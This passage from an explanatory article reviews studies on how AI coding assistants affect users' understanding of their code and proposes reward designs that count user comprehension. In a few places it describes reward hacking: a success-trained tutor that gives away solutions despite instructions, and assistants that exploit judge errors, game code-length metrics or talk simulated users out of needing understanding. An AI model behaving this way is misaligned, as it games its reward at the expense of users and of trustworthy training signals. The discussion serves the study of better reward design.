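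The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. Students could accept or reject its edits and read a summary of what it had done. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and was instructed to help only with syntax, in short text or generic snippets of at most five lines, so these students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Nobody told the students that a test of their understanding would follow.

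A language-model judge scored each game against 15 rules that the students couldn't see, such as that a player can't place a symbol on an occupied square. The score was the share of rules the game met, much like a success check that gives partial credit. Two of the researchers also scored 20 games by hand. They agreed with each other on 98 percent of the rules, and the judge agreed almost perfectly with one of them.

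Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets of it included in the questions. Six were recall questions. In three of these, students picked out the page elements, style rules and functions that their program contained. In the other three, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one that was theirs. The remaining six questions covered three pieces of code that every student had to produce, with one question on each piece's purpose and one on what would happen if it changed. GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong answer options for the recall questions and adapted question templates to each student's code.

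Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way to win (occupying all four corners), red and blue symbols, and a reset button. The judge scored the extended games against 12 rules. Both groups used the restricted chatbot, because the researchers expected a complete ban on AI to be hard to enforce. The task therefore measures whether people can extend their code without an agent, which is a weaker test than having them work without any AI.

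The agent users finished the first version faster and met more of its rules, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions (Cohen's $d$), a difference researchers conventionally call large. The gap varied greatly by type of question.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which elements and functions are in your program? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
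| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 |

Agent users did little better than guessing at recognizing their own code. The gap with chatbot users is the largest in the table, but probably the least important. Chatbot users had typed or adapted their code, so they could recognize their own habits in it, while a language model had written the alternative. Someone who can't tell apart two snippets that do the same thing may not have lost much. The gap was still 23 points on the purpose questions, which matter more.

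The two groups scored about the same on the change questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. The second explanation would be good news for people like the shop owner, who care mainly about behaviour, but the first seems at least as likely. One question was what would happen if a page element were renamed but the code that looks for it still used the old name, and many web programmers could answer that from the snippet alone.

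Because a language model helped write the questions, agent users might have received harder ones. The researchers compared samples from both groups and found no clear difference in difficulty or style. They also gave 12 trial questions to two students who hadn't seen the programs. The students scored 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away.

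### Whether a better program means better understanding

A developer who relies on the success check might hope that people who produce better programs also understand them better. Balepur and colleagues tested this with a regression, a formula that predicts each student's comprehension score from other measurements:

$$\text{comprehension}=\beta_0+\beta_1 G+\beta_2 B+\beta_3 GB+\beta_4 A$$

Here $G$ is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for agent users, $B$ is the student's score on a web-programming quiz taken before the experiment, and $A$ is the share of the 15 rules their game met. The analysis fits the weights $\beta$ to the data. The product $GB$ lets the effect of prior knowledge differ between the two assistants.

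Without $A$, the formula accounted for 40 percent of the variation in comprehension (adjusted $R^2$, which allows for the number of terms). Adding $A$ raised this to 42 percent, and its weight was small and not statistically significant. The quality of the game therefore added almost nothing to the prediction of comprehension beyond which assistant a student had used and how much the student already knew.

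An important limitation of this result is that nearly all the agent users scored highly on the game, whatever their background, and a score that hardly varies can't predict much. Program accuracy might be more informative on a task that the agent often fails. Prior knowledge, by contrast, predicted comprehension in both groups. With the agent, weaker students produced games as accurate as stronger students' but understood them less well.

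In the extension task, the agent users' early lead mostly disappeared. Balepur and colleagues tried to explain this by predicting extension scores from the quality of the first game and the student's comprehension, and both helped. According to the main text, adding them raised the explained variation from 5 to 34 percent, but the figure caption for the same analysis gives 22 percent. Nothing in the paper shows which is right. Both percentages are well above 5 but leave most of the variation unexplained.

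A second analysis estimates that using the agent added about 18 percentage points to the extension score by giving students a better program to start from, and took away about 20 points by leaving them with a weaker understanding of it. Overall, agent users scored about 4 points higher than chatbot users, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The split between these two effects is also less certain than the random assignment suggests. The researchers could randomly assign the assistants but not students' understanding, and students who understood their code may have differed in other ways that helped them extend it.

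A developer who uses only an extension task could therefore miss a loss of understanding, because a well-built program can make up for it.

### What users noticed and what they preferred

The agent users knew that they understood their programs less well. Across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in their scores on the questions. Asking "Do you understand how your code works?" is therefore an easy first check, but it can't replace a test.

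The students still preferred the agent to the chatbot. Even those who had used only the chatbot rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 for future tasks and the chatbot 2.7. Switching between the two scored 4.1. One student saw no point in learning the material when the AI could build the website. Training an assistant on users' preferences would probably not improve their understanding, since these students noticed that they understood less and accepted it.

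Scores also varied with how students used the agent. They sent it only about six requests each, and 79 percent of these requests copied the task's instructions. Students who did this at least once averaged 65 percent on the questions, while those who at some point rephrased the instructions in technical terms averaged 74 percent. Students who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent, which was still below the average chatbot user, while those who accepted changes automatically by sending the next request averaged 62 percent. These groups overlap, and only seven students approved files one at a time. Those seven had also done better on the background quiz, so their reviewing may not have caused their higher scores.

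The code itself may also have affected understanding. Agent users understood their programs better when the programs were shorter and, more surprisingly, when they contained fewer explanatory comments. In one game, the agent added styling that the task didn't require, which gave the student more code to follow. Unrequested additions can reduce a user's understanding as well as their control.

### Finding errors in one's own code

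Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, also found a loss, but a much smaller one. Their 35 participants included students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant solved one short Java problem without a language model, solved another with a chat assistant running on Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of a third. Participants' solutions had to pass a set of tests before they could continue.

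The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs, such as a number that was off by one. The participants searched for the errors without outside help. They did the same with five errors in a ready-made solution to the problem they had only read about. The times in the table come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between the tasks and between the participants.

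| Program | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a language model | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood the code they had made with the assistant less well than code they had written themselves, but clearly better than a stranger's code. The number of errors they found in it was about three fifths of the way from the number for the stranger's code to the number for their own, and their time per error was about four fifths of the way. Part of their advantage over the stranger's code may come from having worked on the problem, whether or not they studied the code.

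The difference between self-written and assisted code was barely statistically significant ($p=0.043$) and small in practice. The assistant saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they later spent half a minute longer looking for errors and missed about one more error in twelve. However, each program was a single short function, and three participants who noticed little or no difference expected it to grow with larger tasks.

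Error-finding tasks measure memory as well as reasoning. Participants said they recognized 59 percent of the errors they found in self-written code, and 34 percent of those they found in assisted code, because they remembered the original. People were slowest to find errors when they had copied much of the task description into their requests and kept most of the generated code. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one said that once the tests passed, anything else was "a problem for my future self".

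Every program in this experiment passed its tests before the search for errors began, but people's understanding of the code still differed depending on how they had produced it. A success check that used the same tests would have given every program full marks.

### Changing code that someone else wrote

Two smaller experiments found no measurable loss, but in both, participants answered questions about existing software that they had to modify. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot. After each one, the students answered eight questions about the website's code, worth 15 points in total. The questions covered what certain functions were for, where to make a change, where to look for a bug, and what removing a piece of code would do.

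With Copilot, the students finished the first of each feature's three parts in about half the time (632 seconds, against 1,282). They also passed more tests, averaging 7.2 of 13 compared with 4.2. Their average comprehension score was 7.27 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.59$).

Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the website, and this familiarity may have hidden a loss of understanding. They may also have been tired by then, which would have lowered the second score. Individual scores varied by about three points, so an experiment with 15 people could miss a real difference of a point or two.

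Some students did well on the task but badly on the comprehension questions. One passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15. Another passed nine tests but got no points for predicting what would happen if someone removed code. Overall, students who passed more tests with Copilot did not score higher on comprehension (the correlation was −0.29, not statistically significant).

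The eight students who scored highest on understanding went back about 11 times to read the code after writing some, while the other seven did so about twice. The lower-scoring students spent 24 percent of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8 percent for the others. Rereading the code may improve understanding, or people who already understand code may be more inclined to check it.

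*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026) studied ten advanced students with some industry experience. Each had up to three hours to repair the user registration in an application of about 35,000 lines, which meant changing five files. Five students could use ChatGPT and the web, and the other five only the web. Three students with ChatGPT finished, compared with one without it.

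The researchers rated each person's understanding as high, medium or low, based on their answers to questions and a sketch of how the system fitted together. The group with ChatGPT and the group without it each had one person rated high, three rated medium and one rated low. Both people rated high finished, and both rated low failed. Among those rated medium, two of the three with ChatGPT finished, and none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may therefore help people finish a job they only partly understand, but with so few participants, the pattern could be due to chance.

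### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Code they had to understand | Understanding with more AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Agent or restricted chatbot | Their own new program | Much worse |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Chat assistant or no language model | Their own new program | Slightly worse |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Copilot or no AI | Mostly existing code | No measurable difference |
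| Anderson and colleagues | 10 | ChatGPT and the web, or the web alone | Mostly existing code | Same ratings |

The kind of code involved most likely explains the difference. People who write a program by hand remember many of its details, and they lose that advantage when an assistant writes it for them. Nobody in the last two experiments had written the existing code, so both groups had to learn it by reading. But these were also the two smallest experiments, and a moderate loss of understanding could have gone unnoticed in either.

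How much work people handed over probably matters too. The agent in the game experiment changed the students' files itself. The participants who looked for planted errors had to move code from a chat window into their own files, which may have given them more reason to read it. The comparison groups also differed. The game experiment compared agent users with chatbot users, so it doesn't show how agent users would compare with people who write everything alone.

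The experiments also had different results on whether people who finish a task understand it. The quality of the game barely predicted comprehension, but in Anderson and colleagues' experiment the people with the best understanding all finished and those with the worst all failed. The difficulty of the work may explain the difference. An agent could build most of the game from the copied instructions, whereas ChatGPT could not reliably carry out the repair across five files. When an assistant needs the user's understanding to finish a job, a passing result is some evidence that the user understands it. That evidence gets weaker as assistants learn to do more of the job alone, so results from older models may overstate how well a passing test indicates understanding today.

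### Documents and data analysis

Equivalent experiments on documents and data analysis are harder to find. Studies of co-written text mostly measure whether people feel that the text is theirs or remember who wrote it, not whether they understand what it says.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach. On a seven-point scale, people felt about 0.85 to 1 point less ownership of the two texts written with AI and reported about 0.9 points less mental effort, while the quality of the writing stayed much the same. Some of the loss of ownership may come from the type of text, since the email was the only text they wrote without AI.

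When the suggestions matched a writer's own style, ownership recovered by about 0.43 points, but the writers also included more AI-written text. People can therefore feel more like the author while writing less of the document themselves. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) reports that writers feel more ownership when they give the AI longer instructions. Neither finding shows how well writers know the resulting text.

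Memory is somewhat closer to comprehension. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people tried to recall whether ideas and passages were their own or an AI's. Any use of AI made their memory worse, most of all when the person and the AI had each done part of the work. Someone who remembers an AI's claim as their own may see less reason to check it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes a useful delayed test for short texts. Two days after writing postcards, participants looked at them again and said how well they remembered each one and who had written it.

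The closest thing to a recall test for documents is an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues with 54 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, people remembered less of essays that a language model had written. Recall alone doesn't show whether someone could defend an essay's argument or revise it when a fact changes. In a fuller test for the library notice, the librarian would explain when the new hours begin and what a visitor should do on a public holiday, then revise the notice alone after the date changes.

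In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants explained aloud what an agent had done to a spreadsheet and why. The researchers measured how deeply each participant understood the changes by counting mentions of steps, reasons for changes, formulas, the agent's mistakes, and particular cells or values. This method tests whether people can explain the work in their own words, but a talkative person can score higher than someone who gives one short, accurate explanation.

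In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), experienced analysts had to decide whether an AI assistant's analysis was correct. In the scenario, an intern, not the analysts, had written the assistant's instructions. One of the errors came from the assistant misreading the values in a column. Finding such an error requires understanding, but the experiment doesn't compare people who did the analysis themselves with people who handed it to an assistant.

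### Limits of the evidence

Most participants in the programming experiments were students, most tasks took less than an hour, and the researchers tested understanding the same day. After six months, people may have forgotten much of the code they wrote by hand, so the gap in understanding could shrink. It could also grow if a project accumulates many pieces that nobody ever understood.

Expecting a test may also matter. Oertel and colleagues describe memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an external aid did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when participants knew about the test in advance. In the game experiment, only 16 percent of students said they had expected to extend their code later. A programmer who knows they will have to maintain a program may read an agent's changes more carefully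 than these students did.

The models are also old by current standards. The game experiment used GPT-4.1, and the five students who had ChatGPT for the registration repair used GPT-4o. A stronger model could widen the gap by leaving people less to correct, but it could also write code that is closer to what they expect and therefore easier to follow. Oertel and colleagues consider both possibilities.

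The main limitation for a developer choosing a reward is that none of these experiments compared assistants trained in different ways. The agent and the chatbot in the game experiment used the same model and differed only in their instructions and in what they could do to the student's files, so the loss of understanding can't be attributed to a task-only reward. Testing that would require training one copy of a model with a task-only reward and another with a reward that includes understanding, then asking users of each to answer questions about the finished work.

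## Adding the user's understanding to the reward

Suppose the shop hires a programmer, who builds the order export with an assistant and will have to look after it. A developer who wants the assistant to leave this person with both a working program and a grasp of how it works can add a second term to the success check:

$$R=S+w\,C$$

Here $S$ is the result of the success check, $C$ is a comprehension score between 0 and 1, and $w$ sets how much full comprehension is worth compared with a passing program. Training needs a value of $C$ for every conversation, and one of Zeng and colleagues' coding runs would have required nearly 30,000 quizzes. The developer therefore needs either a stand-in for the person that is practical at that scale or a different quantity that tends to rise with understanding.

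### Testing the user after the conversation

A tutor's success depends on what the student can do afterwards, so work on tutoring already uses a reward of this kind. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to teach mathematics to a simulated student, which another small model played. They chose problems that the student model could solve alone between 1 and 60 percent of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student answers the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is $r_{\text{sol}}$. Language-model judges also read the conversation. They reject it if the tutor gave away the solution or did not guide the student constructively. The reward is

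$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose stating the answer always leads the student to repeat it correctly, while guiding the student leads to a correct answer with probability $q$. Stating the answer then earns $1-\lambda$ and guiding earns $q$. With no penalty, guiding can never earn more. With $\lambda=0.75$, guiding earns more when students succeed more than a quarter of the time. The table shows results on 500 new problems, where a judge from a different model family looked for solutions the tutor had revealed.

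| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0$ | +36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.5$ | +30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, $\lambda=0.75$ | +25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, $\lambda=1.5$ | +21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor trained without a penalty produced the largest gain, but it gave away nine solutions in ten despite instructions not to. Sometimes it left the student only a trivial step such as "2+3=?". Most of this tutor's gain probably came from copying, because the student took the test on the same problem with the conversation still available. With the penalty, the tutor taught more like a teacher, but the student solved moderately fewer problems. The penalty can't replace the test. When the reward left out the student's success, the tutor gave away only 3.4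 percent of solutions, but the student gained only 7.6 points.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that learning is properly measured by a delayed test on new material, and that no real students took part. The penalty is also hard to apply to other work. A mathematics tutor can reasonably withhold the answer, but an assistant that has written an export has to explain what the export does. The programmer needs to know that "orders with an invalid date go into a separate file", but that sentence also answers an obvious quiz question. Penalizing such sentences would penalize good explanations. It is better to ask questions that the conversation doesn't answer directly, such as what the file will contain after a particular new order arrives.

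### What a simulated user's quiz score measures

A simulated user is a language model with the whole conversation in its input, so it can look up the quiz answers there even if a real user would not have understood them. If the assistant ends every conversation with a list of thirty facts about the program, the simulated user will do very well on the quiz, but a real programmer may skip the list. Training the assistant on the quiz score would make such lists more common.

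Removing the conversation before the quiz doesn't solve the problem. A capable model playing the user can work out the answers from the code, whether or not the assistant explained anything, and without the code it can only guess. Instructing the model to be confused isn't enough either. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox": a capable model playing a partly ignorant learner writes fluent but unreliable replies, because its own reasoning overrides the instruction to be ignorant. Comparisons have found that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and what kinds of mistakes they make. Teachers also found simulated students too attentive. That is a serious fault here, since real users often fail to understand their programs because they have barely read them.

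*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) adds that it is hard to make simulated students improve with practice as people do, and that a system built with ones that haven't been thoroughly checked may be unreliable. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, no single test establishes that a simulated student is valid, and developers should check each one against the behaviour its intended use requires.

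A comprehension reward needs a simulated user that misses and forgets roughly what real users do. In the game experiment, students who used agents understood their code less well than students who used chatbots. Balepur and colleagues have released the students' programs, requests and scores, so a developer could put a simulated user through the same sessions and check whether its scores show a similar gap. A simulated user that scores 95 percent after both kinds of session is useless for this reward.

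A designer might better approximate a real user's understanding by limiting what the simulated user reads, for example to the first 150 words of each reply and only the files that a person would have opened. The assistant would then have a reason to put the important points first, but the limit is a guess about how people read. The designer could also quiz a few hundred real users and train a model to predict their scores from the conversations. Using data from real people seems worth the trouble, since Suh and colleagues found a clear gain with real users only when they trained their simulated user on real messages. But the assistant can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as it does with a language-model judge's, so the developer would have to keep quizzing new people.

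### Rewarding work that a weaker reader can check

Instead of using quizzes, developers can reward output that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. At OpenAI, they trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

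Their remedy trains two models against each other. The *verifier*, a much smaller model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The *prover* writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. For a solution $z$, let $V'(z)$ be the verifier's score minus the average score of the other attempts at the same problem in that role. The prover's reward is

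$$R(z)=\begin{cases}+V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A correct solution loses a point if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the prover's latest tricks, and the prover starts again against that one. The sneaky role matters because a verifier that had never been trained on deliberate tricks would be easy to mislead.

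By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover's were correct more often. But they were correct less often than those of a model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained only on correctness.

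Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models. The solver is trained only to be correct. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. Their version of the older method got only 22.3 percent, though they suggest it may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people could check them more easily.

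The same division of work would suit programs. One model could write an export that passes the tests, and a second could rewrite it so that a small model can follow it, earning a reward only if the rewritten version still passes. The developer can still use the original, so making the code readable need not lower the pass rate.

People can check a solution without understanding it. A reader may confirm in 45 seconds that an answer is right and be unable to change the method a month later. The verifier's computing power also matters. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one of equal size led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that every step of an argument can look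 coherent while the whole leaves out reasoning that only a strong model can supply. For an assistant that works with people, the verifier would have to fail at the same points where those people have trouble.

### Leaving the decisions to the user

Another approach rewards the assistant for increasing what the user can do. *Empowerment*, a term from research on artificial agents, measures how much someone's actions influence what happens later. For a person writing a program, a simple version is

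$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\,\ell^{+}\mid \ell_{1:n})\;\le\; H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next word the person writes, $\ell^{H}_{n+1}$, and the later text, $\ell^{+}$, given the text so far, $\ell_{1:n}$. It measures how much knowing that word helps predict the rest of the program. The right side is the word's entropy, or unpredictability. A predictable word has little influence, so an assistant can write it without taking much control from the person.

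Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train assistants that suggest code as someone types. They take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and train the assistant to continue it for

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

tokens. Here $\hat\pi$ is an untrained model's estimate of how likely the next $i$ tokens are. The assistant thus learns to continue until the combined probability of the text falls to $2^{-\eta}$ and then stop. The method needs no user feedback and no success check.

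Suppose the programmer has started a loop over the shop's orders, and the next few words have a combined probability of 0.90. The code must then either skip an order with an invalid date or stop with an error. These are equally likely, so the probability falls to 0.45. In their simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, which gives a limit of about 0.80, so the assistant stops before the decision. In their experiment with people, they set $\eta$ to 4, which gives a limit of about 0.06. The assistant could then write past three such decisions before stopping.

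In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the best alternative. Eighteen people then worked on a programming problem for 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one. People accepted a slightly larger share of its suggestions, 8.1 percent compared with 6.2 percent, and later deleted less of the accepted text.

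Nobody asked these people to explain their programs, so the effect on comprehension is unknown, though it could plausibly be positive because people remember code they wrote themselves. However, a language model wrote the "human" programs in the training data, and all the problems were programming puzzles, which depend less on the user's preferences than a shop's export does.

The formula also doesn't reliably identify the decisions that matter, because predictability is a poor guide to importance. A variable's name is hard to predict but usually unimportant, while a default that most shops share is easy to predict but may be wrong for this shop. As the model that estimates probabilities improves, it will predict more of the user's choices, and the assistant will make more of them itself. The strong assistant in the invented example about takeover stopped asking for the same reason.

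A more literal version of the idea would take the assistant away at the end and reward it according to whether the user can add a refund column alone. With real users, this is the extension task. With a simulated user, the score would depend mostly on how well the program is organized and how capable the simulating model is. It would be a reasonable measure of how easy the code is to maintain, but we would learn little from it about the person.

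### Readable code as a substitute

The approach that takes the least computation is to reward features of the program that tend to go with understanding, because software can measure them in every conversation without a simulated user. In the game experiment, the 27 agent users better understood shorter programs with fewer comments. Balepur and colleagues found the same for programs with less information, a measure that combines a program's length with the number of different symbols in it.

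These correlations are exploratory and come from a small group. Contrary to the correlation for comments, several students said that comments, well-named functions and separate modules had made their programs easier to extend. One said that the comments showed where to add features, but that not reviewing the code properly had made the rest much harder to understand. Balepur and colleagues conclude that good code is not enough on its own. A developer who penalized comments because of the correlation could remove something that helped.

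The assistant can also satisfy such measures without making the code clearer. It can compress ten plain lines into one dense line, or delete the handling of a rare case that no test covers. A safer rule uses length only to choose between programs that pass the same tests, and stops rewarding cuts once the program is about as short as a competent programmer's version. That would discourage a thousand-line repair for a small bug without encouraging code that is too dense to read easily.

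### How much understanding should count

Suppose a developer has a trustworthy comprehension score and compares two styles of assistant. The fast style delivers finished programs, which pass 95 percent of the checks, and users score 0.55 on comprehension. The explaining style works in stages and discusses each one. Its programs pass 80 percent of the checks, and users score 0.85. Under $R=S+wC$, the explaining style wins if

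$$0.80+0.85\,w>0.95+0.55\,w,\quad\text{that is, if } w>0.5$$

If the designer instead makes the two weights add up to 1, so that $R=(1-w)S+wC$, the same calculation gives $w>1/3$. At that threshold, comprehension still has half the weight of success, one third compared with two thirds.

The effect of $w$ also depends on how the comprehension score is scaled. If the quiz has two options per question, correcting for guessing turns 0.55 into 0.10 and 0.85 into 0.70. This doubles the gap between the styles, so the explaining style now earns the higher reward at any $w$ above 0.25 in the first formula. If a developer picks a weight before settling the quiz, later changes to the quiz can change how much understanding counts.

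A *minimum requirement* is an alternative to a weighted sum that gives the success score only if comprehension reaches a set level, and no reward otherwise. The table uses each style's average as the score for every conversation in that style.

| Reward | Fast style | Explaining style |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Success + 0.25 × comprehension | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Success + 1 × comprehension | 1.50 | 1.65 |
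| Success, if comprehension is at least 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Success, if comprehension is at least 0.7 | 0 | 0.80 |

In a weighted sum, a good result on one term can make up for a bad result on the other. With $w=1$, a broken program that the user understands almost perfectly earns 0.9, nearly as much as a working program that the user can't explain at all. Counting comprehension only when the program passes prevents this, but it also changes the weight that the explaining style needs to win. If passing and understanding are independent, that weight must be above 0.95, because one in five of the style's programs fails and earns nothing.

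A minimum requirement suits cases where the user must understand certain things, such as how to switch the export off. It gives the assistant no reason to explain anything beyond that minimum. Like all-or-nothing test scoring, it can also stall training when every conversation falls below the minimum, whereas a weighted sum still gives the best of them a higher reward.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried both forms. In their strict version, any rejection by a judge replaces the whole reward with $-\lambda$, so the student's success no longer counts. At $\lambda=1$, the strict tutor gave away 5.3 percent of solutions and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points, while the tutor trained on the weighted sum gave away 18.4 percent and raised it by 24.7 points. With a larger penalty, $\lambda=1.5$, the weighted-sum tutor gave away only 5.4 percent and still raised the solve rate by 21.2 points. When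 both kinds of tutor could plan privately before replying, the strict version did slightly better on both measures (6.9 percent and 20.5 points, against 7.4 percent and 17.0 points for the weighted sum at $\lambda=1.5$). The experiment doesn't settle which form is better, but it does suggest starting with a weighted sum and raising the penalty.

### Whether understanding belongs in the reward

Many users want only the product. Someone converting a file once has no reason to learn how the script works, and nearly everyone relies on software they couldn't explain. In the game experiment, one student wished the agent had shown where the code was supposed to go, while another called the chatbot that made people write their own code "totally useless". Balepur and colleagues argue for supporting understanding but accept that productivity may be enough for a personal project.

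Testing users also takes effort. Twelve questions at half a minute each take six minutes, which is more than half of the time the assistant saved people in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, about ten minutes of programming. An assistant that explains everything takes up users' time even without a quiz.

Rewarding understanding also risks paternalism. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an agent could detect low-effort requests, such as pasted instructions, and nudge the user to review the code and rephrase the request in technical terms before the agent continues. This might help a student, but the shop owner doesn't know the technical terms, and an experienced programmer with a throwaway script would be right to resent the delay.

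A more fundamental objection is that understanding may stop being useful as assistants improve. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some developers already let a coding agent diagnose and repair code that nobody on the team understands, and rely on tests to confirm the repair. It also lists the practice of making sure that a program can be regenerated instead of preserving the program itself. If that works, a reward for understanding trains the assistant to teach users something they will never need.

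But tests cover only what someone thought to test, so somebody still has to notice that a repaired export now leaves out refunds. The same source uses the term *comprehension debt* for the result of such shortcuts, in which teams accept code before anyone can explain, change or maintain it safely. One developer described the habit as "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." That may be sensible for a prototype, but it becomes a problem when a customer asks why an invoice is wrong.

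The objections are strongest against a single weight for everybody. A designer can instead let the weight depend on the hidden goal:

$$R=S+w(z)\,C$$

The weight $w(z)$ is zero in exercises where the simulated user only wants the file, and positive in those where the user will have to maintain the program, defend an analysis to a manager or sign a notice. As in the exercises on takeover, users' remarks hint at whether they need to understand the work, and the assistant can also ask. Users who only want the file are no worse off, except that they may have to answer one question. Balepur and colleagues hold that support for understanding "should at least be an option", and this weighting would make it one.

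Telling a success-trained assistant to explain more when a user asks might not have the same effect, since the tutor trained only on the student's success gave away solutions despite its instructions. Adding the other term to the reward did not make the model much worse at other work. The strict tutor lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points on three general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Users don't always choose what they will later want. One student in the game experiment rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A user's choice can also hurt someone else, such as the colleague who inherits the export. An employer can therefore reasonably require the person who will be responsible for the work to understand it, just as it can require a code review, even if that person would rather not.

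Before the conversation starts, the designer should specify in the hidden goal whether the user's understanding counts toward the reward. Otherwise, the assistant could earn an easier reward by persuading the simulated user that understanding is unnecessary.

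## Trying the trained assistant with real people

Almost every training result so far comes from conversations in which a language model played the user. An assistant that has learned to satisfy a simulated user may do no better than it did before training with the shop owner, who types half a sentence, skips a question and forgets what they asked for ten minutes ago.

### Why gains can disappear

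Suh and colleagues explain the risk in the terms of reinforcement learning. Let $o_t$ be the conversation up to the user's $t$-th message and $a_t$ the assistant's reply. The user then determines how likely each continuation is:

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)$$

A language model instructed to act as a user tends to react in much the same way every time. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An assistant trained with the simulated user gets little practice with such reactions, and it may learn habits that work only with that user.

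Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, attribute the narrowness of simulated users to assistant training. Developers train models to write complete, well-organized and unambiguous text, but most people don't type requests that way. They also found that better assistants made worse simulated users. On a measure of how much the wording of opening messages varied, real users scored 94.01 percent, while GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.42 percent.

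The researchers then trained a model on real users' messages to play the user. With this simulated user, GPT-4o's success rate as an assistant in coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. In one coding conversation, the simulated user stated the requirements correctly but in a roundabout way, and the assistant failed. A small model may also garble requirements, so a harder simulated user isn't necessarily a more realistic one. Still, the drop shows that an assistant's success rate can depend heavily on who supplies the requirements.

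### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues measured what this means for real users. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. Language-model judges supplied the reward, so no success check was involved. They built four simulated users from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

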